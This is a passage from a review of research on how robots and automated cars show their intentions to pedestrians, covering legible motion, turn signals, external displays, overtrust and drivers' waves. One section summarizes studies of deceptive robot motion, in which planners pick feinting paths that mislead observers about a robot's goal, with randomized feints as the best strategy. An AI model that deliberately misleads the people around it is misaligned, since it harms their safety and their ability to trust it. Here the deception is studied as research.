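When the robot meant to yield, people passed in front significantly more often in both planned conditions than at baseline. The difference between 94% and 72% was not significant. When the robot meant to go first, the signal made a significant difference, with 11% passing in front compared with 50% for planned motion alone and 55% at baseline. (The reported statistics suggest that the researchers analysed each person's three scores as if they came from three different people. This usually makes a test less sensitive, so the signal may have helped in the yielding trials too.)

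The signal therefore helped most clearly where motion was hardest to interpret. A person can notice a robot slowing early, but a robot that is going first looks much like one that hasn't slowed down yet. At baseline, even a yielding robot slowed only when it was very close, and people relied mostly on its starting distance.

Path lengths differed less. When the robot meant to yield, only the combination of signal and planned motion gave a significantly shorter path than the baseline, by 37 centimetres. When it meant to go first, planned motion gave a significantly shorter path than the baseline both with and without the signal. Adding the signal to planned motion did not shorten paths significantly further in either case. Trust differed significantly between all three conditions, but the researchers measured it with a single question.

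People also differed in how well they could use the robot's motion as a cue. Without signals, bolder walkers soon discovered that the robot would slow down for them. More timid walkers hung back, and because the robot did not wait for people who were far away, it sometimes drove on even when it was meant to yield. These walkers then didn't see it slow down, which would have reassured them.

No condition in the experiment combined the signal with baseline motion, so the results can't show how well the signal works alone. The researchers also didn't test whether people would rely too much on a signal. They sent no false signals, and the practice trials gave people good reason to trust the true ones.

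### Motion that shows a goal early

Che and colleagues' robot moved informatively as a by-product of planning around a person, but a robot can also plan directly for informative movement. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that people often confuse. Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal.

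Predictable motion can be slow to reveal a robot's goal. If a robot reaches straight for one of two bottles that stand close together, its motion is predictable, but for much of the reach a person watching can't tell which bottle it is reaching for. If its hand first swings out, away from the other bottle, the motion is less expected but shows the goal sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics. They assume that observers expect a robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. When a robot has moved from its start *S* to its present position *Q*, the probability that its goal is *G* is

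P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − C − V_G(Q)) × P(G),

where *C* is the cost of the path so far and V_G is the lowest possible cost of reaching *G* from a given point. The exponent is zero if the robot is on the cheapest route to *G*, and becomes more negative the more of a detour it has made. A path's legibility is the average probability of the true goal G* along the way:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to *t*) f(*t*) d*t* / ∫ f(*t*) d*t*

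The weight f(*t*) is larger early on. It could equal the time remaining, for example. A path's predictability is exp(−*C*), where *C* is now the cost of the whole path, so the path with the lowest cost is the most predictable.

Suppose a robot is facing a wall 4 metres away, with one door a metre to the left of centre and another a metre to the right. Assume that each extra metre makes a route about 20 times (e³) less probable. If the robot heads directly for the right-hand door, an observer should be 78% sure of its goal after 2 metres. If it heads 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead until it is in front of the door, the observer should be 91% sure after the same distance. The second route is only about 15 centimetres longer.

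Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory online with 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Viewers identified the goal sooner or more accurately when the motion was legible, scoring 6.75 on average, compared with 5.73 for predictable motion. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. The effect was statistically significant but small.

The assumed cost function may be part of the problem. For HERB, the supposedly predictable motion matched people's expectations no better than the legible one. The researchers asked five other people how they expected HERB to reach for the bottle and got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other bottle.

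A robot can also exaggerate too much. In some cases the legibility score keeps rising as the path gets stranger, but when 297 people watched the dot, exaggeration helped only up to a point. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident and more often right about a moderately exaggerated path than about an extreme one. The extreme path made more of them suspect that the dot was heading for neither goal, a possibility the formula leaves out because it considers only the goals on its list. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be.

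Legible motion may have other benefits. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which it improved people's trust, comfort and sense of safety.

### Motion that misleads

A robot that can calculate what an observer will infer from its path can also choose a path that misleads the observer. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, used the same formula but minimized the probability that an observer would assign to the robot's true goal.

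The researchers first asked six people to draw deceptive paths. In 67% of cases, the path exaggerated the robot's movement towards a decoy goal before turning to the real one. Other paths switched between the goals or stayed midway between them for as long as possible. The formula can generate all three kinds of path. In a test with 313 viewers, the decoy path deceived the most people, followed by the midway path and then the switching one. The decoy path became less deceptive as the robot turned, and in an earlier test 65% of viewers guessed the robot's real goal near the end of the path.

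A deceiver has to leave its direct path to feint, but the detour may be short. In the two-door example, the robot could head straight for the left-hand door for 2 metres and then turn to the right-hand one. An observer would be 78% sure of the wrong door just before the turn, and the robot would have travelled only 42 centimetres further than necessary. The detour gets shorter as the goals get closer together.

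Deception also affected what people thought of the robot. Twelve people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles a robot arm was reaching for and grab it first. After two honest rounds, the robot feinted. People then trusted it less but rated it a better opponent. Seven thought it had meant to deceive them. Three of the other five attributed the odd movement to the way the arm worked, so people may not recognize a cue as deceptive even after it has fooled them.

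A feint works less well when the robot repeats it. If there are two goals and the robot always feints toward the wrong one, an observer who notices the pattern can predict that it is heading for the other one, so the feint becomes as informative as an honest movement. Dragan and colleagues calculate that the robot's best long-run strategy is to feint at random half the time, so that the observer learns nothing from its early motion.

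Recent planners extend these strategies. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), a simulated agent follows a moving false goal before turning to the real one. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a planner that produces legible or illegible motion for several observers at once.

### Turn signals in a corridor

A robot could also avoid ambiguous motion by using a familiar signal. In *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018) put strips of lights on a robot to work like a car's turn signals, and had people walk towards it head-on. The signals hardly helped, even though nearly everyone knows what they mean on a car. According to *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018), the robot and the person got in each other's way in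 90% of passes.

This fell to 20% when the robot had first made a turn with its signal on, in the person's view, at the far end of the corridor. The researchers call this a *passive demonstration* because nobody explained the signal or called the turn a lesson. The demonstration seems to have taught people the missing convention in a few seconds, though it may also have helped by drawing their attention to the lights.

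It is hard to know what a robot's lights mean without a demonstration. *Human-Robot Communication*, a study of lights that show what a robot is doing, found that robots signal different states with overlapping combinations of features such as colour and flashing pattern. It suggests standardizing these combinations.

Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, tested a signal they hoped people would understand without a demonstration. A screen on the robot showed a head that turned towards the side the robot was about to take. Each of 27 people walked down a corridor towards the robot once and saw either the head or the lights. The robot signalled 4 metres from the person and began to steer at 2.75 metres, which left too little time to react to the steering alone. It always moved to its left, against the North American habit of passing on the right. In preliminary tests,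 the robot and the person had come into conflict every time it did this.

With the lights, the robot and the person still came within a metre of each other, which counted as a conflict, in all 11 passes, compared with 8 of 16 with the turning head. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers removed the screen when they tested the lights, and a screen at the front may be easier to notice.

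Hart and colleagues describe the head turn as an implicit cue, since people read one another's gaze without thinking of it as a message. But its purpose makes it an explicit signal, because the head on the screen can't see and turns only to inform people. Its advantage is that people already know how to interpret it, but it is as easy to fake as a signal light.

A misleading glance can also make people get in each other's way. In a busy university building, two of the researchers walked towards oncoming pedestrians and sometimes looked in the opposite direction to the one they were about to take. When they looked the wrong way, 49% of 73 encounters ended in a swerve, a brush or a collision, compared with 30% of 43 when they looked where they were going. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.045). A colleague recorded these conflicts and could presumably see where the two were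 looking, which may have influenced the colleague's judgement of some borderline cases.

### Showing which side to pass

A robot in a corridor can also use its motion to show which way it will go. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, point out that pedestrians need to know on which side the robot will pass, not where it is ultimately going. If the robot moves only to make its destination clear, its best path is a straight line to the far end of the corridor, even when someone is in the way.

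They compared five ways of controlling a robot in a corridor 2 metres wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth past it, meeting it head-on each time. The researchers measured how long before the closest approach the person and robot were on course to pass with their centres at least 0.8 metres apart. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

| What the robot's motion showed | Safe passing settled in advance | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
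|---|---|---|---|
| The passing side already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| A side chosen to suit the person | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| A side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| No deliberate indication | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| The destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

All three ways of showing which side the robot would take settled the encounter significantly earlier than showing its destination or showing nothing. Showing the destination was no better than showing nothing. People rated the robot as significantly more competent when it adapted to them than when it chose a side at random, and some said the robot that chose at random didn't adjust to how they walked.

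Goyal and colleagues take the earlier settling times as evidence that people worked out the robot's intent sooner. This may be partly true, but a robot that moves aside increases the predicted gap even if the person hasn't understood its intent. When asked how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, people gave similar answers in all five conditions. They were responding to something, though, because the robot never did more than about a quarter of the avoiding.

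The random version also helps to separate the effect of clear motion from the effect of following custom. In most encounters in the study, the person and the robot passed on the customary side, but with the random robot this happened only about half the time. Encounters with the random robot still settled earlier than those with a robot that gave no deliberate indication. Custom therefore matters less when the robot's motion shows its side early enough.

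The researchers repeated three of the conditions with another 45 people, who listened to a passage and answered questions on a phone as they walked. Encounters again settled earlier when the robot deliberately indicated a side, at 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach in those two conditions, compared with 0.81 seconds when it did not. Goyal and colleagues had expected legible motion to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no evidence that it did. The distracted walkers' ratings of the robot no longer differed significantly between conditions, although their movements around it did.

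## A yielding light on an automated car

People who cross in front of a car today get very few explicit signals. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic*, recorded 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. No driver sounded a horn, and only two flashed their headlights. Drivers gestured in 19 of the 475 encounters where observers noted what their hands were doing. Right of way mattered far more. At a zebra crossing in Munich, 73% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian, while none of 25 did at a spot in the city without a zebra crossing.

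The researchers also questioned 144 of the pedestrians just after they had crossed. Most had relied on cues from the vehicle, especially its speed and distance, and about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. In *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, Dey and Terken (2017) similarly found explicit communication "rare to non-existent" in videos of busy traffic.

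These findings come from six sites, all on roads with a speed limit of about 50 km/h, but drivers may signal more at low speeds or in a standoff. The observers also gave up recording eye contact because they couldn't tell when it happened. Even a rare signal can be useful if people need it only when the car's motion leaves them in doubt.

### Braking that a pedestrian can read

If pedestrians rely mostly on a car's motion to judge its intent, an automated car could plan its braking so that they understand it. Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025) describe such a planner in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*. It is based on earlier findings that pedestrians decide in two stages. They cross at once if the car is far enough away, and otherwise wait for clear signs that it is yielding.

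The planner describes the car's motion with two numbers. The time gap τ is the car's distance from the crossing point divided by its speed, and *r* is the rate at which that gap changes. At a steady speed, the gap shrinks by one second every second, so *r* is −1. If the car brakes at a constant rate, just hard enough to stop at the crossing point, *r* stays at −½. The gap therefore keeps shrinking until the car has almost stopped, even though the car is yielding. Only harder braking makes *r* positive, so that the gap grows while the pedestrian watches.

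The chance that a pedestrian sets off at a given moment is then

0.63 / (1 + e^(−1.2(τ − 5))) + 0.37 / (1 + e^(−1.7(*r* − 0.5))).

The first term rises with the time gap and the second with the rate of change. In the model, the pedestrian makes a new decision every second.

A car is initially 40 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second. The table uses the formula to show its position two seconds later for three ways of driving.

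| What the car does | Speed | Time gap | Chance of setting off at that moment | Chance of having set off by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 10 m/s | 2 s | 4% | 27% |
| Brakes at 1.25 m/s², to stop at the crossing point | 7.5 m/s | 3 s | 11% | 39% |
| Brakes at 2.5 m/s², to stop 20 m short | 5 m/s | 5 s | 63% | 82% |

The car in the second row is yielding, but the pedestrian can hardly tell. Braking twice as hard makes the intent much clearer, but it also makes the ride somewhat slower and less comfortable.

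The planner weighs these costs against the time the pedestrian is likely to spend waiting. It generates many possible speed profiles, estimates how the pedestrian would respond to each, and picks the one with the best total score. When the car started 30 metres away, it kept a steady speed. Strong but brief braking scored worst at that distance because it was uncomfortable and too unclear to make the pedestrian cross. At 40 metres the car yielded, braking hard enough for the time gap to grow. At 90 metres it sped up slightly because the model predicted that the pedestrian would cross almost immediately anyway. Extra braking was worthwhile only at intermediate distances, where Che and colleagues' robot also signalled.

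Amann and colleagues have tested the planner only in simulation. The model also treats each decision as if it were the pedestrian's first. Someone who has just refused a gap will probably refuse a similar one a second later, so the model may predict that people start crossing sooner than they do.

People may not understand more unusual movements at all. De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, describe a study in which 1,104 people watched animations of a car that moved sideways in its lane to show that it would stop. Moving towards the pedestrian made people expect the car to stop, but the effect was small. Few seemed to understand the movement, and many thought it was an error or that the car was avoiding them.

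### What a light adds

An external display could show pedestrians sooner whether an automated car will stop. In *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021) combined a display's messages with different ways of driving to see whether pedestrians relied on the display or the car's motion. The display helped most when the car was slow enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave doubt about whether it would stop. When the display and the motion contradicted each other, pedestrians relied on the motion.

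Test-track work by Dey's group, in which people moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross, fits this pattern. *Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the display affected people's willingness to cross when the car braked gently or early, but not when it braked aggressively or kept its speed. Presumably, hard braking had already convinced people that the car would yield, and the display couldn't convince them when the car wasn't slowing.

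The timing of the display matters too. De Winter and Dodou report an experiment by de Clercq and colleagues in which people held down a button whenever they felt it was safe to cross. The simulated car always began to brake 35 metres away, and its display changed to "yielding" at 50, 35 or 20 metres. People felt safe earlier with a display than without one, and the gain was largest when the display changed at 50 metres. As one would expect, the display saved the most time when it gave people information they couldn't yet get from the car's motion, but that is also when they couldn't check it.

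Using a virtual-reality simulator, Dietrich, Tondera and Bengler (2020, *Automated vehicles in urban traffic*) found that a yielding display clearly shortened the time people took to start crossing. The distance at which the car began to brake had mixed effects.

How much a light helps also depends on whether people already know it. In *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, Lee and colleagues had 40 people each make 144 crossing decisions in a simulator they could walk around in. Half sometimes saw the car flash its headlights as it began to brake, and the other half sometimes saw a band of cyan light pulse slowly around its windscreen. People set off about a second earlier with the headlights than with no signal, starting in the first block of trials. The light band had no effect until people had seen it at least 12 times, and then they set off only about a fifth of a second earlier. The headlights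 were visible from further away, but the researchers doubt that this explains the whole difference and think familiarity helped.

But familiarity has a drawback. Lee and colleagues compared the same two signals in the experiment described earlier, in which the car braked either for the participant or for a red light. The next table shows the share of trials in which people set off while the car was between 6 and 39 metres away, when its intention was hardest to judge.

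| Signal as the car began to brake | Car yielding to the participant | Car braking for the red light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Pulsing light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

The flashing headlights made people about one and a half times as likely to set off, whether or not the car was yielding. Because the headlights flashed whenever the car braked, they didn't help people tell the two cases apart. People were twice as likely to go when the car was yielding as when it wasn't, which is no better than with no signal. People also had more collisions with the familiar signal than with the new one.

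### When the light comes on and the car doesn't stop

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when a car shows its yielding light but, unlike a car braking for something else, doesn't slow down.

Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds, where they could see their own bodies and walk freely across a virtual lane 4.2 metres wide. A car came round a corner at 48 km/h. It either kept that speed or braked, starting 33 or 43 metres away and stopping 3 metres short of the pedestrian. The light was a bright white band that pulsed around the top of the car and on its grille. The researchers had brightened it because some people in pilot tests overlooked it. The consent form explained what the light meant.

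Each block of 12 trials had six cars that yielded with the light on, two that yielded without it and four that drove on without it. After three blocks, participants had seen the light 18 times, and the car had stopped each time. In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed. The researchers repeated this failure in trial 50, after another normal block.

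The analysis left out seven participants who had been on the road, or already across it, when the car drove past in more than six of the 18 trials in which it didn't yield. Some had walked out with hardly a pause, and the car sometimes ran them over. Excluding them makes the main result more convincing, because they were careless whatever the car showed. Before the first failure, almost none of the remaining 53 had been on the road when an unlit car drove past.

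At the first failure, 35% of participants were on the road when the car passed. Nearly everyone had stopped at the kerb beforehand. Those who then stepped out did so as soon as the light came on, and realized too late that the car wasn't slowing. Some stepped back, but others were more than a metre into the lane, and the car hit them.

Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to predict from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record. After 18 stops out of 18, it gives (18 + 1) / (18 + 2), or a 95% chance that the next car with its light on will stop. That is high, but below the 99% that the pedestrian in the earlier example needed before stepping out. There was also very little time to correct a mistake. At 48 km/h the car covered the 38 metres in 2.8 seconds, and someone walking at 1.4 metres per second needs 3 seconds to cross the lane.

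### Early and late lights

The researchers had also divided the participants into two groups. For one group, the light normally came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other, a second after. When the light worked, the early-light group stepped onto the road sooner. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the first failure to mislead this group more often, but the groups did not differ significantly.

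This is perhaps the study's most worrying result. People in the early-light group were used to seeing the light while the car was still at full speed, so for the first second a failure looked exactly like a normal trial. In the late-light group, a yielding car had always slowed by 8 to 11 km/h before its light came on. These people had never seen a car at full speed with its light on, yet about as many of them walked out as in the early-light group. They may have ignored the car's motion, or they may have looked and missed the difference. Studies that Lee and colleagues cite have shown that people are poor at noticing small changes in the speed of a distant car.

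The groups did differ at the second failure, when nobody in the early-light group was on the road as the car passed but some of the late-light group still were (about a fifth, judging by the reported significance level of *p* = 0.019). Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early-light group had learned to wait a moment and check that the car was slowing. After the first failure, that group did step onto the road later than before. With a late light, people may have had too little time to learn this habit. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and it is based on very few people.

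### How trust recovers

After every trial, participants rated their trust in the car from 1 to 10. In the failure trials, average trust fell to about 2, while perceived risk rose above 7. Both recovered in the very next trials, though not completely. In the early-light group, trust was significantly lower in the block after the first failure than in the block before it. In the late-light group, the drop was smaller and not quite significant.

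Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, had already found a similar recovery. In their virtual-reality experiment, a car showed a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. Eighteen people met the car 12 times each. For nine of them, the display was wrong in the ninth trial, showing either the green figure on a car that drove on or the yellow hand on a car that stopped. Their ratings of safety, trust in the display and confidence in the car dropped sharply in that trial and recovered in the next.

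The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from the average ratings of nine people in each trial. Holländer and colleagues also report significant differences between the groups in perceived safety and confidence, and attribute them to the malfunction. But over the whole experiment, the people who saw the malfunction gave higher ratings, averaging 4.31 out of 5 for safety, compared with 3.88 for those who never saw one. The groups probably differed for some other reason.

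They interpret the quick recovery as a possible sign of overtrust. Another of their findings supports this, since 16 of the 18 participants said at the end that the car had behaved as they expected, including at least seven of the nine who had seen a false display. Still, some recovery is reasonable. By Laplace's rule, one failure after 18 successes lowers the chance that the next lit car will stop only from 95% to 90%. But this roughly doubles the chance that it won't stop, so a careful pedestrian should wait longer.

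Trust ratings may be a poor guide to what people will do. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* distinguishes overtrust, an attitude, from the overreliance it can lead to. In Kaleefathullah and colleagues' study, the group that saw the light come on late gave ratings at the bottom of the scale after the first failure, yet some of them walked out again at the second.

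### Why the experiments disagree

Dey and colleagues found that people relied on the car's motion when it contradicted the display. In Holländer and colleagues' experiment, all nine people who saw a false display waited. But about a third of Kaleefathullah and colleagues' participants stepped into the path of a moving car.

Part of the disagreement with Holländer and colleagues may be due to chance. Only four or five of their participants saw the dangerous combination, a green figure on a car that drove on. If each had a 35% chance of stepping out, there would still be a 12% to 18% chance that all of them waited. The other participants saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped, and they kept waiting even after it had stopped. They too followed the display rather than the car's motion, though in the safe direction.

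How long people have to check the car's motion may matter more. Holländer and colleagues' car appeared 39 metres away at 30 km/h, and at that speed it would have reached the pedestrian in just under five seconds. People who crossed did so an average of 13 seconds after the trial began. That time includes a short walk before the car appeared, but most of them had probably seen the car stop, or nearly stop, before they set off. A false light poses little danger to someone who waits that long.

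It may also matter whether people expect the display and the car's motion to disagree. A participant who often sees this happen soon learns to check one against the other. Lee and colleagues' experiment with the red light supports this. In one trial out of five, the signal accompanied a car that wasn't yielding, and people became more cautious as the trials went on. Kaleefathullah and colleagues' participants had 18 reliable trials before the first failure, which is closer to what pedestrians would experience if the lights on real cars rarely failed.

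Another possible explanation, though only a partial one, is that sliders and ratings measure willingness, while people in the simulator actually had to walk. Someone who has stepped out has to get back to the kerb if they change their mind, whereas someone moving a slider can adjust their answer continuously as the car approaches. But Oehl, Nordhoff and colleagues, in *Highly Automated Vehicles’ Implicitly and Explicitly Communicated Intents to Interact with Pedestrians*, used only ratings and still found that people relied too much on the light when it disagreed with the car's motion. They repeated online experiments from Germany, Japan and Singapore with Dutch and British participants. In all five countries, a light that showed the car's intention made people more willing to cross than a static light or none, and the overreliance differed only slightly between countries.

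Overreliance therefore probably extends beyond one simulator or one country. But the 35% figure comes from one set of conditions: a bright light whose meaning people had been told, a fast car and a perfect record. It isn't an estimate of how often pedestrians would step out in front of real cars, partly because the simulator had no sound and nobody in it could get hurt.

### Showing how sure the car is

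If people trust a light too much, a car could show how confident it is. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to do this, text and motion, in virtual reality with 26 people. The car always projected a green zebra crossing onto the road when it stopped. In two conditions it also braked smoothly and displayed the words "Pedestrian Detected" with a figure of 90% or 20%. In the other two it slowed, sped up again and then stopped, changing speed more abruptly when its confidence was low.

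People found the percentages easier to notice and more intuitive than the uneven motion, and the percentages made them feel safer and trust the car more. But they weren't told what the signals meant, and some misread them. Four people took the percentage for the battery level. Seven recognized the uneven motion as uncertainty or hesitation, while others thought the system had a fault or the car had changed its mind.

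The car's motion also affected how confident it seemed more than the displayed number did. On average, a car that braked smoothly while displaying 20% seemed more confident than one that hesitated. This makes it hard to tell how much of the difference in trust came from the display and how much from the smooth braking.

A more basic problem is that the percentage stood for the car's confidence that the pedestrian wanted to cross, and the car was designed to stop even when this was low. One participant said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, which treats the figure as the chance that the car will stop. Since the car stopped every time, the figure couldn't help people predict whether it would. To help someone decide when to cross, a display would need to give the probability that the car will yield, and cars showing 90% would have to yield about nine times out of ten. Even then, it might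 often be better to wait. Another participant felt unsafe crossing at 95%, which seems sensible given the danger of being hit.

### Does a car need a light?

Some researchers think automated cars would be better without displays. De Winter and Dodou summarize the case that Moore and colleagues made for this in 2019. Pedestrians already cross without explicit signals, and often can't see the driver because of glare, darkness or sunglasses. When Moore and colleagues sent out a car with nobody visible in the driver's seat, most people crossed without noticing anything unusual and hardly changed how they walked. Pedestrians may therefore not need a display to replace the driver's gestures.

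De Winter and Dodou also object that designers had proposed 70 different displays by the middle of 2019, with little agreement about colours, symbols or words, and that displays may distract people, confuse them or lead to overreliance. In a busy urban area, pedestrians often failed to notice a light strip on a car, so the benefits found in quiet simulators may be smaller on real streets.

Supporters of displays argue that a display needn't replace anything. An automated car has already planned its next few seconds, and a display can reveal that plan before the car acts on it. Human drivers have few ways to do this. The supporters' main evidence is De Clercq and colleagues' results with the early display.

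Many pedestrians would also like displays. In that experiment, 23 of 28 people ranked the car without one last. Among people who met an automated shuttle with a display in real traffic, 17 called such communication necessary, eight helpful but not necessary, and five unnecessary. Most of the people who overlooked the light strip also liked the idea of a display. These preferences are weaker evidence than a measured improvement in safety.

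De Winter and Dodou also dispute the claim that drivers' gestures don't matter. In one car park, pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. In an online experiment, eye contact from the driver made people more willing to cross, but only when the car was slowing down or waiting. Dey and colleagues found their display most useful in much the same situation, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Explicit signals can be unnecessary in most encounters and still help in the few where the car's motion is unclear.

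Their last argument draws on a European study of 56 crashes at junctions involving pedestrians or cyclists. Of these people, 36 had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation. Some had wrongly assumed that the driver had seen them and would adjust, so motion can mislead people as well.

It is less clear that a yielding light would have prevented those crashes. A car that hasn't noticed a pedestrian won't show the light, so the only warning is that the light is off. Like an unlit indicator, an unlit yielding light tells pedestrians little unless yielding cars nearly always show the light. In Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the yielding cars had no light, and six of the 18 unlit cars that people met before the first failure stopped for them.

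## Waves, flashed headlights and "Walk" displays

A driver who stops for a pedestrian and waves them across sends two messages. The first is "I will stop", which the driver can make true by keeping a foot on the brake. The second is "you may go", which is true only if nothing else is coming, and the driver doesn't control that. The difference hardly matters on a narrow lane with no other traffic, but on a wider road another vehicle can make the second message false even if the driver stays stopped.

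### The car in the next lane

Suppose a road has two lanes in the same direction. The driver nearest the kerb stops and waves a pedestrian across, and the pedestrian walks past the car into the next lane, where a second car is still moving. The stopped car blocks the pedestrian and the second driver from seeing each other. Nobody has deceived anyone, since the first driver did yield as signalled.

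American traffic engineers call this a multiple-threat crash. *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (Zegeer, Stewart and colleagues, 2005) compared 1,000 marked crosswalks with 1,000 similar unmarked crossing points. Of the 188 pedestrian crashes at the marked crosswalks, 33 were of this type, compared with none of the 41 at the unmarked ones. We would expect this if drivers stop more often at marked crosswalks, because the crash can't happen unless a driver stops first. The figures don't show how many of the drivers who stopped also waved.

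A driver's wave can be strong evidence that the driver will stay put but weaker evidence that it is safe to cross. Suppose, for illustration, that the pedestrian is 99% sure the waving driver will stay put, but that a car is approaching in the next lane one time in five and half of those cars fail to stop. The next lane is safe 90% of the time, so the whole crossing is safe only 89% of the time. A more emphatic wave would hardly help, since it could only raise the 99%. The pedestrian would gain much more by pausing at the far edge of the stopped car and looking around it.

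A driver's wave can give a pedestrian some information about the next lane if the driver has checked the mirror first, but the pedestrian usually can't tell whether the driver has.

Courts have had to decide how much assurance a driver gives by waving someone across. In *Sweet v. Ringwelski* (1961), a driver in Michigan stopped and waved a ten-year-old across the road, and a car in the next lane hit the child. The state's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the waving driver negligent. A child may well take an adult's wave to mean that the whole road is safe, and a driver could be expected to foresee that.

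In the English case *Clarke v Winchurch* (1969), a bus driver stopped and flashed his headlights to let a car pull out in front of him, and a moped rider who was overtaking the bus collided with the car. The Court of Appeal took the flash to mean only that the car could come on as far as the bus was concerned, and held that the bus driver was not liable. On this reading, the flash meant "I will stop", and the car driver still had to check whether it was safe to go.

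### What a flash means

A headlight flash is harder to interpret than a wave, because drivers use it both when they are giving way and when they are about to go first. Suppose that in one town 30% of drivers who will give way flash their headlights, and 10% of those who won't give way do so as a warning. The flash has a likelihood ratio of 3, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the driver would give way should raise that estimate to 75%. If the percentages are reversed in the next town, a flash should lower the estimate from 50% to 25%. A visitor who doesn't know the local habit would do best to ignore the flash.

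The UK Highway Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to let other people know they are there, and never to assume that someone else's flash is an invitation to go. It also tells drivers not to wave or flash pedestrians across at zebra crossings, because another vehicle may be approaching.

If every driver followed the first half of the advice on flashing, a flash would only be a warning. The second half protects people from drivers who don't follow the first, and there are evidently many of them. People are also quick to act on a flash. In the earlier experiment with the red light, a flash made them more likely to set off even when the car wasn't braking for them.

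### Displays that describe and displays that instruct

An external display on an automated car can separate a description of the car, such as "Braking", from an instruction to the pedestrian, such as "Walk". Researchers call the first kind of message allocentric and the second egocentric.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested both kinds with 45 people on a virtual four-lane road. Automated cars approached in the two lanes ahead of the participant, at 14 km/h and four seconds apart. The cars in each lane had no display, a describing display ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instructing one ("Walk" or "Stop"). Each person saw all nine combinations twice, once when only the cars in the near lane yielded and once when only those in the far lane did. The headset recorded where participants looked.

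The researchers defined two ways in which a yielding car's display could mislead someone:

- *Misled by the near car.* The near car yields and the far one doesn't. The person spends less than a minimum time looking at the far-lane cars, and also waits less than a minimum time before entering the far lane.
- *Misled by the far car.* The far car yields and the near one doesn't. The person spends less than a minimum time looking at the near-lane cars, and also waits less than a minimum time before starting to cross.

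They set these minimums from trials in which the yielding cars had no display, so "misled" means that a participant looked and waited unusually briefly, not that a car hit them. Nobody asked participants what they had believed.

| Display on yielding car | Display on other car | Misled by near car | Misled by far car |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk" | None | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| "Braking" | None | 15.6% | 11.1% |
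| "Walk" | "Stop" | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| "Walk" | "Driving" | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| "Braking" | "Driving" | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| "Braking" | "Stop" | 31.1% | 11.1% |

When only the yielding car had a display, "Walk" misled three to five times as many people as "Braking". This is probably because "Braking" describes one car, so the pedestrian still has to think about the others. "Walk" sounds like a conclusion about the whole road, although it is based only on what one car is going to do.

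The practice trials may have strengthened this effect. Only one lane had traffic and every car had a display, so participants could cross safely by following a single display. Real pedestrians might learn the same habit on quiet streets and carry it over to busy ones.

A display on the other car mostly protected people against a misleading "Walk", but 47% were still misled when the near car showed "Stop" and the far car showed "Walk". Two instructions to the same pedestrian can contradict each other, while "Braking" on one car and "Driving" on another can both be true. But contradiction can't fully explain the result, because only 4% were misled when the near car showed "Walk" and the far car showed "Stop".

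When the near car showed "Braking", about 30% of people were misled if the far car also had a display, compared with 16% if it didn't. With 45 people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The first two rows of the table show the firmest result, because the gap there is large and in the same direction in both lanes.

### Faster decisions and smaller margins

A single display did help people decide. They waited 11.7 seconds on average when no car had a display. A display only in the near lane cut this to 7.6 seconds if it gave an instruction and 8.9 if it gave a description. A display only in the far lane cut it to a little over nine seconds. But when cars in both lanes had displays, people waited between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, longer than with none.

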